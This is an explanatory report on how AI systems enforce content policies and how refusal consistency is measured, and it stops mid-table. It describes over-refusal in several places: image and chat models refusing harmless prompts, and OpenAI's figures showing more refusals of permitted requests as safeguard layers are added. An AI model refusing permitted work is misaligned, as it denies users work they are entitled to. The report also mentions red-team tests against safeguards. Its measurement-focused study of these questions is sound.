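# How Consistently AI Models Enforce Their Content Policies, and Whether Users Can Infer the Boundaries

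## What decides whether an AI system fulfils or refuses a request?

Providers of AI systems that write text or make images set a content policy, the rules for what a system may produce. They enforce it mostly with software, which often treats nearly identical requests differently. In tests that the Guardian published on 1 October 2026, Google's assistant Gemini removed a Catholic nun's habit from a picture at the reporter's request. Gemini at first refused to remove the hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman, on the grounds that it could not take clothing or head coverings off people without their consent, according to SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026). That reason applies equally to the habit, so a user who had seen only one of the two responses could not have predicted the other.

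### The path of a request

Enforcement is what a deployed system does with a request, regardless of what the written policy says. Several parts of the system, called guardrails, apply the policy, and any one of them can block a request.

A written policy has no effect until engineers turn it into training examples, instructions and filters. Users see only the written policy, and often have to search for it. A University of Chicago team read the public policies of 14 generative AI tools and found that most platforms carefully listed what they prohibit. But the practical guidance was scattered across terms of service, FAQs and support pages, and few platforms explained how to appeal against a decision.

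An operator, a company that builds its own product on a provider's model, often sits between the user and the provider. Operators can place standing instructions ahead of the user's prompt, and they can add or relax checks. Runway, a company that makes video-generating models, applies a default level of moderation to developers who reach its models through its API (the interface through which one program calls another). Those developers can choose a less strict setting for recognisable public figures, according to Runway's *Content Moderation System*. Scenario, a platform that offers image and video models from many providers, adds a check for two ByteDance video models that compares reference pictures with the faces of well-known people, according to its *Content Policy & Copyright*. The operator's choices can matter more than the model. OpenAI's image model DALL-E 3 refused to draw Mickey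 Mouse when a journalist used it through ChatGPT, but Microsoft's Bing tool, built on the same model, did not block copyrighted characters at all, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader smoking pot*.

A filter then checks the request. The filter is usually a separate model that only judges whether the text or an uploaded picture breaks a rule. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety report released with its September 2026 image generator, describes a language model that checks each request before it reaches the generator, and a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, that then examines all the text and pictures that enter the generator.

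Some systems also rewrite the request, adding or removing details before passing it to the generator. OpenAI has done this with requests that named politicians, for example. Researchers can study the rewriting only when it results in an image, because the systems tested in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) returned no revised text for requests they refused.

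A request that passes the earlier checks reaches the model, which may have been trained to refuse some requests. Chatbots learn to refuse from examples of good and bad answers, and the refusal is text that the model writes. An image generator on its own can't refuse this way. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) sent 1,809 prompts about characters, celebrities and logos to fourteen image generators. The three they ran on their own machines refused nothing, while all eleven commercial services refused at least some prompts. Training can still steer an image model away from certain content, as the researchers point out, but the result is a different picture rather than a refusal.

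The last check is a filter on the output. It can catch prohibited content that was not evident from the request, but it can also block a harmless request because of something the generator added. On Scenario, a job fails quickly if the request is blocked, but it can fail when the progress bar is almost full if the finished video or its soundtrack is blocked.

Each added layer increases over-refusal, the refusal of requests that the policy allows. OpenAI measured this effect for an earlier generator in its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), using a deliberately difficult test set of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get round the safeguards. With filters on only the request and the output, the system scored 0.955 for avoiding unsafe output and 0.941 for avoiding over-refusal. When the chat model could also refuse, the safety score rose by 1.6 percentage points to 0.971,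 while the score for avoiding over-refusal fell by 8.5 points to 0.856.

### Runway's checks before, during and after generation

Runway's *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes the order in which the company's checks run. In its ordinary mode, Runway scans the user's text and any uploaded picture or video, generates the result if these pass, and scans the result before showing or blocking it.

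Real-time video can't follow this order, because the user watches the video while the model is still generating it. Runway therefore designed three checks for its upcoming real-time models. Before generation, the system runs a faster scan of the input. During generation, it sends frames from the live stream to CoPE-B, a moderation model from Zentropi, and halts the stream if CoPE-B finds a problem. After generation, it scans the whole video before the user can download or share it, because a frame that looks harmless alone may be objectionable in context.

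Only a fast enough model can do the middle job. CoPE-B uses only 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each judgement, and a review takes under half a second on average. In Runway's tests, the input scan stopped the worst content, but borderline inputs sometimes got through and produced a glimpse of prohibited material before the stream stopped. The same borderline request may therefore show nothing in ordinary mode but a fraction of a second of video in real-time mode, even though the policy is the same.

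Besides these checks, Runway filters its training data and trains its models to avoid certain kinds of content. People review user reports and appeals, and Runway automatically suspends users who repeatedly trigger the filters.

### Thresholds and chance

Filters of this type commonly give each request a score, say between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to break a rule, and block requests that score above a threshold chosen by the provider. If the threshold is 0.70, a request that scores 0.69 passes and one that scores 0.71 does not, even if they differ by a single harmless word. Lowering the threshold blocks more prohibited requests but also more permitted ones, and raising it does the reverse. No threshold separates the two perfectly if some permitted requests score higher than some prohibited ones. In practice, the boundary between what a system usually fulfils and what it usually refuses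 is therefore a zone, even though the threshold is exact.

Errors also add up when a request has to pass several filters. If three filters in a row each wrongly stop 3% of permitted requests, and their mistakes are independent, then 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or about 91.3%, of permitted requests get through all three. The system wrongly refuses the other 8.7% or so.

Whether the model itself refuses can depend on chance. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a raw score z for every possible next token, then draws one at random with probability proportional to exp(z/T). T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. In a simplified case, an answer can begin with only two words, one leading to refusal and the other to compliance, and the refusing word scores exactly 1 higher. The model then refuses about 73% of the time at a temperature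 of 1 and about 97% of the time at 0.3. As the temperature approaches 0, the refusal rate approaches 100%. The random seed is the number that starts the sequence of random draws, so the same seed gives the same draws if all other conditions are identical.

A model's decision on the same prompt can vary even at temperature 0. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful prompts, with five seeds each. At temperature 0, between 4.9% and 12.0% of the prompts, depending on the model, received more than one kind of decision. Larsen attributes this partly to tiny differences in how graphics processors carry out arithmetic, and partly to mistakes by the language model that labelled the answers.

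In many image generators, the seed sets the random noise from which the picture starts. Outsiders cannot always control it. *CuRe* (2025) reports that DALL-E 3 had no dedicated seed setting, so the researchers wrote the seed into the prompt instead.

Some mistaken refusals are consistent rather than random. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in image generators, includes a request to show a bartender after taking a customer's order, and Google's Nano Banana 2 refused it on all three seeds. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools on the design of interactive stories, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 repeatedly rejected four harmless creative prompts as prohibited "cyber" content.

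### What the user sees

A request has one of four outcomes for the user. The system may fulfil it. It may fulfil part of it, as when a chatbot gives limited information with warnings or Runway halts a stream that has already begun. It may refuse, openly declining or blocking the request. Or it may make a silent substitution, changing the request or leaving something out without telling the user.

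Researchers who study text usually classify outcomes they can see in the answer; Larsen, for instance, sorts answers into refusal, partial compliance and compliance. Silent substitution is harder to count because the user receives a normal-looking result. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 with prompts designed to produce prohibited images. The model called Sunburst returned a safe image for 77.0% of them, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to an unsafe image that the user would have seen. A refusal rate alone would not show that most of these prompts produced a permitted image. OpenAI does not report how many of the safe images lacked something the user had asked for.

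If a requested element is missing from a picture, that does not prove it was deliberately removed. Hoag and colleagues report 56 requests for pictures of the actor Daniel Craig, some by name and some by description. The systems refused 7, and an automated detector found a recognisable celebrity or other protected subject in 19 of the resulting pictures and none in the other 30. Some systems may have altered the face or kept celebrities out of the training data. But the descriptions were also rather generic, and a vague description produces a vague likeness even without a guardrail.

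### Kinds of inconsistency

Uneven enforcement takes several forms, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

- Between repeats, the user sends the same request again and gets a different decision. Scenario warns its customers of this with Kling V3, a video model from the Chinese company Kuaishou.
- Between paraphrases, the two requests ask for the same thing in different words. Kling V3 also blocks some harmless scenes, by Scenario's account, merely because the user has chosen an energetic word for a visual effect.
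- Comparable requests differ only in a detail that the policy does not treat as relevant, such as whose religious dress is in the picture. The researchers behind *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias* found that DALL-E 3 refused 72% of prompts about politics for mainland China, against under 17% for English-speaking countries. They allowed up to 25 attempts per prompt, so bad luck is a poor explanation.
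- Over time, a provider may tighten or loosen enforcement. OpenAI's video app Sora 2 went from making copyrighted characters freely to refusing even some in the public domain in little over a week, according to 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails*. Tightening is not the rule, though. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, repeated their spring tests of election disinformation on six image generators and found real safety improvements at only one company.
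- Between modes of one product, the same provider may apply different layers. When the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested OpenAI's models through the API, OpenAI objected that this was not the typical consumer experience of ChatGPT.
- Between providers, the gap can be very large. On the prompts of *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests and OpenAI's GPT Image 2 for 0.3%.

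### Justified differences and hidden causes

Not all of these differences are faults. Context can change what a request means. A question about a lethal dose means something different in a hospital's software than in a chat with a distressed teenager. Providers may also set different policies and change them over time. When OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o in March 2025, its head of model behaviour announced in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company was moving away from blanket refusals in sensitive areas and towards preventing real-world harm. Legal pressure can make providers more restrictive. TechRadar reported that Google's tools began to block many requests for Disney characters after Disney sent a cease-and-desist letter.

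A licence is another good reason to treat requests differently, but the usual mistake is to treat licensed and unlicensed requests alike. A game studio may ask for pictures of a character it owns. Scenario warns such customers that the automated classifiers in Google's models cannot distinguish licensed use from infringement, so the studio may be blocked like anyone else.

A deliberate rule and a malfunction can look the same to users. ChatGPT flagged links to the Republican fundraising platform WinRed as potentially unsafe but did not flag similar links to the Democratic platform ActBlue. OpenAI blamed a technical glitch, according to OECD's *ChatGPT Flags Republican Fundraising Links as Unsafe, Raising Bias Concerns* (2026). Users who saw only the warnings could not check that explanation.

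Error messages do not show which layer acted either. Most of the commercial services that Hoag and colleagues tested returned one general code for filtered content. That code could mean that a name was on a blocklist, that a classifier had flagged the wording, or that the system had made a picture and then discarded it. Nano Banana had no such code, so the researchers had to treat its "unknown" error as a sign of moderation. Operators know little more. Scenario's support staff can find out which provider rejected a job and whether the input or the result was at fault, but providers do not tell them exactly what was flagged.

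The layers also change with little outward sign. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes safeguards built on the same foundations as the previous version's. The card for version 2.5 uses almost the same wording, but also reports that OpenAI continuously retrains the safety classifier and has changed its safety policies.

One way to separate the layers is to test the same model with and without the commercial service built around it. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) does this for an Alibaba image editor, comparing the company's paid API with the openly released model underneath, which the researchers ran themselves on the same 5,940 inputs. A difference between the two suggests that the service caused it. But some of the API's blocks appeared only as "Error code: 404", and the researchers could not establish the cause. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for models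 that a provider keeps on its own servers.

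## How can the consistency of refusals be measured?

A consistency test repeats a request, either unchanged or with one feature changed, and checks whether the system makes the same decision. Outsiders can run these tests without knowing which guardrail acted, because they need only the requests and the responses.

### Test designs

The simplest method is to send the same request repeatedly. Larsen sent every prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Repeats are worthwhile even at temperature 0, which turns off random sampling. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) used no random sampling, yet only 12% to 58% of the language models' responses were identical from one run to the next, and 1.0% to 4.3% of the refusal verdicts changed.

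Paraphrase tests reword a prompt but keep its meaning. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) generated five paraphrases of each of 2,000 prompts from public test sets. They kept a paraphrase only if software rated it close enough to the original in meaning, different enough in spelling, and neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe, which left about 10,000 prompts.

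A third design changes one detail, such as who is asking. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) put a line invoking the authority of a lawyer or a supreme court in front of otherwise unchanged requests. Such a line also changes the prompt's length and tone, so the study tested paraphrases of it as well. Paraphrasing hardly changed the number of refusals out of 200 for Meta's Llama (11 against 12 for the lawyer, 15 against 16 for the court), but for another model, Apertus, it raised refusals for the lawyer from 34 to 57. Both versions produced far more refusals than the bare request, so the effect was real, but a single wording would have given a poor estimate of its size.

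Researchers can also change a detail that should affect the answer. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. The task stays the same within a set, but the target changes from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen and then to one from a toxin or a tightly regulated organism. They sent each prompt five times to 19 language models. A model that refuses only the riskiest version may be applying its policy correctly, so a statistical difference in how it treats two requests is not enough to show inconsistency. Researchers also have to check whether the requests are comparable under the policy.

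Researchers detect changes over time by resending a fixed set of requests. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat the same 3,121 Wikipedia articles every two weeks. They used the same version of each article throughout, so later edits could not affect the results. In August 2025 they saw GPT-4.1's refusals of content about Israel increase substantially without any announced policy change.

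Existing chat logs can sometimes replace an experiment. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, searched logs from 15 language models for nearly identical prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Kireyev wanted to know how many users a refusal drives away, but the matches also show inconsistent decisions on real users' requests. Small differences in wording between the prompts may explain some of those decisions.

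### Flip rate and the Safety Stability Index

The flip rate is the share of tested requests that received more than one kind of decision. A request that flipped once in 20 tries counts the same as one that flipped constantly.

Larsen's Safety Stability Index (SSI) distinguishes the two. For one request it is the largest share of tries that received the same label:

SSI = (tries with the most common label) / (all tries)

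One request for a copyrighted passage drew 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full answers, so its SSI was 10/20, or 0.50. Larsen calls a request unstable if its SSI is below 0.8, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 tries agreed, but acknowledges that this cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. The SSI cannot fall below one third because there are only three possible labels.

Flip rates depend heavily on the number of tries. Suppose a system either refuses or fulfils a request, and refuses it with probability p on each independent try. The chance that n tries all end in refusal is pⁿ, and the chance that they all end in fulfilment is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of mixed decisions is therefore

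1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance of refusal on each try | 2 tries | 5 tries | 10 tries | 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 90% | 18% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% | 99.8% | almost 100% |

The same system, with a 90% chance of refusal, can thus appear to have a flip rate of 18% with two tries or 65% with ten. Two published flip rates are comparable only if both studies used the same number of tries. The SSI is less sensitive to the number of tries. Its expected value for the same 90% chance of refusal is 0.91 at two tries and 0.90 at ten.

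Another solution is to measure how often one of two randomly chosen tries of the same request is refused and the other isn't. If the model refuses with probability p, this happens with probability 2p(1 − p), or 18% when p is 0.9, regardless of how many tries the researcher makes. If r of n tries ended in refusal, 2r(n − r) / (n(n − 1)) is an unbiased estimate of that probability. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies similar reasoning to test scores, separating the variance between questions from the variance between repeated answers so that neither figure depends on the number of repeats.

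More tries still give a better estimate of p. In Larsen's data for Llama 3.1 8B, a single try matched the majority label of all 20 tries for 92.5% of prompts, three tries for 95.1% and ten for 97.8%. These figures slightly overstate the accuracy of the larger samples, because the tries being checked were among the 20 that determined the majority label.

### Agreement between pairs

Consistency across pairs of requests, such as paraphrases, can be measured by overall agreement, the share of pairs in which both requests received the same decision. This share can be high simply because refusals are rare.

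Take an invented example of 100 paraphrase pairs. The system refuses both requests in 5 pairs, splits its decision in 10 and fulfils both in 85. Overall agreement is (5 + 85)/100, or 90%. Agreement on refusals leaves out the pairs in which neither request met a refusal:

agreement on refusals = (both refused) / (both refused + split)

Here that is 5/15, or 33%. The 33% is far more informative than the 90% for a user who has just seen one wording refused or is about to see one refused.

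Cohen's kappa (κ) takes a different approach and subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if the two decisions were independent. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose the ten split pairs divide evenly, so that the system refuses 10% of the first wordings and 10% of the second. Then Pₑ = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. This gives κ = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

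The next table compares this example with another invented system that also splits its decision on 10 pairs but refuses much more often.

| | Refusals rare | Refusals common |
|---|---|---|
| Both refused | 5 | 45 |
| Split | 10 | 10 |
| Both fulfilled | 85 | 45 |
| Overall agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement on refusals | 33% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

Agreement on refusals also has a weakness, because it doesn't account for chance. A system that refused half of all requests at random would refuse both requests in 25 pairs out of 100 and only one of the two in another 50, which also gives 33%. If it refused 10% at random, the figure would be only about 5%. The 33% in the example is therefore well above chance, but a stricter system might reach the same figure by chance alone.

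Kappa can mislead in the opposite direction when one outcome is very common. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a medical question-answering dataset in Bangla, two raters agreed on 90.4% of items. But each had marked 95% of the items "agree", so the expected chance agreement was 90.5% and kappa was −0.011. Statisticians dispute whether this is a flaw. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023), Gwet objects to how kappa estimates chance agreement, while Kraemer and colleagues argue that high reliability is hard to show with any measure when nearly all the cases are alike. For refusals, the safest course is to publish the three counts (both refused, split, both fulfilled) so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer. To calculate kappa, they also need to know which request the system refused in the split pairs.

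### Separating wording from chance

When a system refuses one wording of a request but answers another, the difference may be due to chance rather than the wording. For example, if a system refuses each of two wordings 75% of the time, a researcher who tries each once will get different decisions 37.5% of the time.

Repeating each wording solves the problem. In another invented example, the system refuses one wording with probability p₁ = 0.9 and the other with p₂ = 0.6.

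- Between the wordings, the decisions differ with probability 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42.
- Two tries of the first wording differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.
- Two tries of the second differ with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so the average disagreement within a wording is 0.33.

In the example, chance accounts for most of the disagreement between the wordings (0.33 of 0.42). The excess is 0.42 − 0.33 = 0.09, which equals (0.9 − 0.6)². The same relationship holds for any two probabilities p₁ and p₂, because disagreement between the wordings is p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂, average disagreement within them is p₁ + p₂ − p₁² − p₂², and subtracting the second from the first leaves (p₁ − p₂)².

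Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, extend this idea to many questions and many wordings. They studied whether models answer correctly, but the same arithmetic works for refusals. The total variance has three parts:

total variance = variance between items + variance between wordings of an item + variance between repeats of a wording

The first part is large if a model consistently refuses some requests and consistently fulfils others. Only the second part measures sensitivity to wording. Romanou and colleagues ran each wording once, so they could not separate the second part from the third, and they treat their estimate of the wording effect as an upper limit. Anonto and colleagues also ran each prompt once, but they set the temperature to 0, which reduces the problem without removing it.

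Chance can account for a substantial part of the variation. For creative writing tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes about 11% of the variance in originality and about 34% of the variance in fluency (the number of ideas) to differences between repeated answers. The prompt explained only 4% of the variance in fluency, so a researcher who took one sample per prompt could easily have mistaken noise for an effect of wording.

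### Local measures of "semantic confusion"

Measures of agreement count contradictory decisions. Anonto and colleagues also try to measure how severe each contradiction is. They call it semantic confusion when a model refuses a prompt but accepts another with the same meaning.

Their method starts from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that software can compare meanings. For each refused prompt r, it finds the five accepted prompts whose embeddings are most similar. It then calculates a confusion score for each accepted neighbour a:

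CS(a, r) = 0.4 × drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast

Drift is the average distance between the embeddings of matching tokens in the two prompts. Probability shift is the average difference in the probability the model assigned to those tokens. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a whole text, and perplexity contrast is the difference between the two prompts' perplexities, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

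The average of the five scores is CI(r), the confusion index of that refused prompt. Three figures then summarise a model:

- The Confusion Index is the mean of CI(r) over all refused prompts.
- The Confusion Rate is the share of refused prompts for which CI(r) is at least 0.75.
- The Confusion Depth is the standard deviation of CI(r), which shows whether confusion is evenly spread or concentrated in certain prompts.

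These scores provide information that a refusal rate doesn't, since two models that refuse equally often can have very different scores. But it is unclear whether the scores measure inconsistency. The search covers the whole collection and sets no minimum similarity, so every refused prompt has five nearest accepted prompts, even if none of them is a request for the same thing. The score also rises as the two texts become less similar according to the model, so an unrelated neighbour can produce more "confusion" than a true paraphrase. In a comparison of several groups of prompts, the index was highest for paraphrases that kept the original's spelling but drifted from its meaning.

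The Confusion Rate is also very sensitive to its threshold of 0.75. The nine models' average indices all lay near it, between 0.670 and 0.754, so small differences in the index became large differences in the rate. Counting split decisions within each original group of paraphrases would be cruder but easier to interpret.

### Errors by automated judges

Large tests produce too many responses for people to read, so researchers usually have another language model, known as a judge, label them. Two numbers describe its accuracy when it looks for refusals. Sensitivity is the share of real refusals that it labels as refusals, and specificity is the share of other responses that it correctly labels as something else. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how errors of both kinds distort a measured rate. Applied to refusals, their formula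 is

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a system really refuses 5% of requests, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The measured rate is 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.25%, nearly double the truth. Researchers can reverse the calculation:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

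They first need people to label a sample of responses, so that they can estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

Judge errors distort flip rates even more. If a system fulfils a request on all ten tries, and the judge independently mistakes 5% of fulfilled requests for refusals, there is a 40% chance that the request will appear to have flipped. Larsen detected such errors directly by looking at prompts for which a model had given character-for-character identical responses on all five tries at temperature 0. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, still assigned mixed labels to 9 of 154 such prompts for Qwen 2.5, though to only 1 of 643 for Llama. The flip rate also depended on the choice of judge. On the same Llama responses, it was 27.3% with Claude and 32% with a larger Llama model, even though the two judges agreed on 89.1% of the responses that both labelled (κ = 0.62).

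Comparisons between requests go wrong if the judge is less accurate on one side. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a new system is 2 percentage points better than an old one but appears a quarter of a point worse, because the judge's sensitivity is 3 points lower for the new system. A test that changes the language of a request or the group it mentions could go wrong in the same way. Rewording requests may also make the judge's task harder. After researchers transformed the queries in *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety test, automated judges disagreed with the reference labels more often in 45 of 49 combinations of judge and topic. Apparent inconsistency in the tested system may therefore come from the judge.

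Using several judges helps because results can depend heavily on which judge is chosen. In a safety test analysed in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, while the prompt's wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5%. But adding judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten judges provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A small sample labelled by people can expose shared mistakes that adding similar judges cannot.

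A simpler method is to search responses for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but". It always gives the same text the same label, but it misses refusals that don't use the listed phrases. Weidener and colleagues compared a phrase-matching program with a panel of three judges on 150 prompts. The two methods agreed in 97.3% of cases, and in all four disagreements the program had missed a hedged refusal. Dai and colleagues compiled their list of phrases from each model's first round of responses. If a model later words its refusals differently, its measured refusal rate could fall even though it refuses just as often. They also excluded responses that neither repeated the text nor openly refused, so their refusal rates do not cover silent substitution.

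### Partial answers, changed meanings and unseen updates

Researchers must decide how to count partial answers, which give some help but withhold the rest. Larsen's average flip rate was 24.9% with three separate labels. It fell to 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance and to 11.4% when they counted as refusals. Much of the apparent flipping was therefore between refusals and partial answers, which may matter less to a user than a switch from refusal to full help.

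Weidener and colleagues use five labels: compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal (the model answers a narrower or different question), direct refusal, and no usable response. Direct and indirect refusals made up 30.2% of responses. The total is 47.3% if partial and unusable responses are included, so a study that reports only "refusals" needs to define the word. Indirect refusal also includes some cases where a model substitutes different text without saying so. For images, researchers would have to check whether each requested element appears in the picture.

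Automated judges have particular trouble with answers that combine a refusal with other information. In tests of *SARSteer* (2025), a safeguard for models that process speech, people checked 500 labels from an automated judge. The judge had wrongly marked 43 responses as unsafe. All 43 began with a clear refusal and then gave harmless information, such as advice on prevention.

A paraphrase may also change what the user is asking for. In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026), researchers asked a model to recommend doctors, nursing homes and other services, using several wordings. The model never refused when the wording requested a list. For doctors and nursing homes, it refused 64% to 84% of the time when the wording asked for advice or whom to trust. That may be inconsistent enforcement, or the model may be treating personal advice differently from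 a list of names, as a policy reasonably could.

A similarity score cannot establish whether two requests are equivalent under a policy. "Write a poem praising the mayor" and "Write a poem mocking the mayor" differ by one word, but a policy might distinguish between them. Anonto and colleagues accepted paraphrases with a similarity score as low as 0.60, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Romanou and colleagues used a stricter test, checking whether each altered question kept the same correct answer. Their judge found 5 failures among 2,400 questions, and people who checked a smaller sample mostly agreed. Requests that a system may refuse often have no single correct answer, so the equivalent check is to have people who know the policy decide whether it treats both wordings alike.

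Finally, the system may change during a test. If a researcher sends all the original requests on Monday and all the paraphrases on Friday, an update on Wednesday will look like an effect of wording. Mixing the two sets in random order avoids this, and resending a few control requests throughout can reveal the update. The risk is greater in long tests, such as those by Dai and colleagues, where each round of queries takes about ten days.

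Researchers also need to record how they accessed the model. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific claim about human populations. One model refused in all fifteen runs through one interface, but the same version gave the claim a score of 25 every time through the API. Because the results were consistent within each route, testing only one would have missed the difference.

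### Why perfect consistency does not prove that a policy is good

A system that refuses everything scores as perfectly consistent, with a flip rate of 0, an SSI of 1 and 100% agreement on refusals. Kappa is undefined for it, because observed and expected agreement are both 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures how much models' answers to survey questions vary. To avoid mistaking constant refusal for a stable opinion, it records a model's variation as undefined rather than zero if the model gives fewer than two usable answers.

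Refusing very often has almost the same effect. A system that refused 95% of requests at random would show about 90% agreement on refusals. Kimi K2.6, one of the models that Weidener and colleagues tested, refused about 95% of their prompts, so a high agreement score for it would be weak evidence that it distinguishes carefully between requests.

Weidener and colleagues therefore report Youden's J as well:

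J = (share of high-risk requests refused) − (share of harmless requests refused)

A system that refuses everything has a J of 0 (1 − 1), and so does one that refuses nothing (0 − 0). Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh in how often it refused.

A high J also does not prove that a policy is good. The high-risk prompts in *RefusalBench* still described legitimate research, so a provider might reasonably decide to allow them, and refusing them would then be over-refusal. J also does not show whether a system treats comparable requests equally. A system could always refuse jokes about one politician and always write them about another. Its decisions would not vary between repeats, and it could still have a high J on a biology test.

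## How often do language models change their decision on the same request, and why?

When researchers send each harmful request to small open models 20 times, the models change their decision at least once on about a quarter of the requests. Decisions on requests for copyrighted text are by far the least stable. Only partial figures exist for newer and larger models. They suggest that around a tenth of the harmless requests these models refuse would sometimes get an answer if repeated.

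### Repeating the same harmful request

Larsen gave four open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters each, the 876 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections that researchers use to test safeguards. Each model answered every request 20 times, for a total of 70,080 answers. The table uses the labels that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the answers. Larsen first published the study in December 2025 and revised it in October 2026.

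| Model | Flip rate, 5 tries at temperature 0 | Flip rate, 5 tries at temperature 1 | Flip rate, all 20 tries | Requests with an SSI below 0.8 | Refusals, share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% | 6.7% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% | 12.0% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% | 10.4% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% | 11.8% | 92.5% |

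Qwen 3 8B had both the highest refusal rate and the highest flip rate, and Gemma had the lowest of both.

Many of the requests that flipped got a different label on only a few tries. When the larger Llama model judged Llama 3.1 8B's answers, 32% of requests flipped, but more than half of those (17.7% of all requests) still received the same label on at least 16 of the 20 tries.

How well a single try reflects the model's usual decision depends on the temperature. For Llama, a single try matched the majority of all 20 tries 92.5% of the time, but that figure combines four temperatures. Within a single temperature, one try matched the majority of five tries 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.

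Some flips come from the judge rather than the model. When Larsen kept only the answers that both judges had given the same label (agreement between the judges was κ = 0.62), the flip rate for Llama and Qwen 2.5 fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Judge errors may not account for the whole drop, because this filter also removes answers that really are borderline.

Larsen ran the models without a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before the user's text). The results therefore describe how small models decide on their own, not how a commercial product with several guardrails does. Larsen leaves open whether larger models behave the same way.

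### Why copyright requests stand out

Larsen also sorted the requests into 12 categories. Four of them show how unevenly the instability is spread.

| Category | Requests | Mean SSI | Requests with an SSI below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 112 | 0.568 | 89.3% |
| Misinformation | 30 | 0.822 | 20% |
| Hacking | 118 | 0.862 | 22% |
| Self-harm | 15 | 0.990 | 0% |

The mean SSI for copyright requests was 0.568, so the most common decision accounted for only 11 or 12 of the 20 tries on average. One such request received 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers.

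Larsen suggests that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm but not on whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful at all. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. Another possible reason is that small models have memorized many texts only in part, so an attempt to comply may look like a partial answer. A partial answer can also be correct, because a policy may allow a model to quote a few lines of a song but not the whole lyric.

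The category figures are less reliable than the overall flip rates. Larsen assigned the categories by keyword search and does not name the model or judge used. The figures also imply about 132 unstable requests in copyright, hacking and misinformation alone, but Larsen's highest total for any one model is about 125. Some requests may count in two categories, or the figures may come from different analyses. Neither explanation could account for a gap as wide as the one between copyright and self-harm.

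A model's flip rate therefore depends heavily on which requests are in the test. Copyright requests made up only 13% of Larsen's set but, on these figures, about 100 of them were unstable. The same models would have had much lower flip rates on a test without copyright requests.

### Rewording the request

Anonto and colleagues tested models on paraphrased prompts instead of repeated ones. The false refusal rate in the table is the share of their roughly 10,700 harmless prompts that a model refused. The Confusion Rate is the share of those refusals that scored at least 0.75 on the paper's confusion index.

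| Model | False refusal rate | Confusion Rate |
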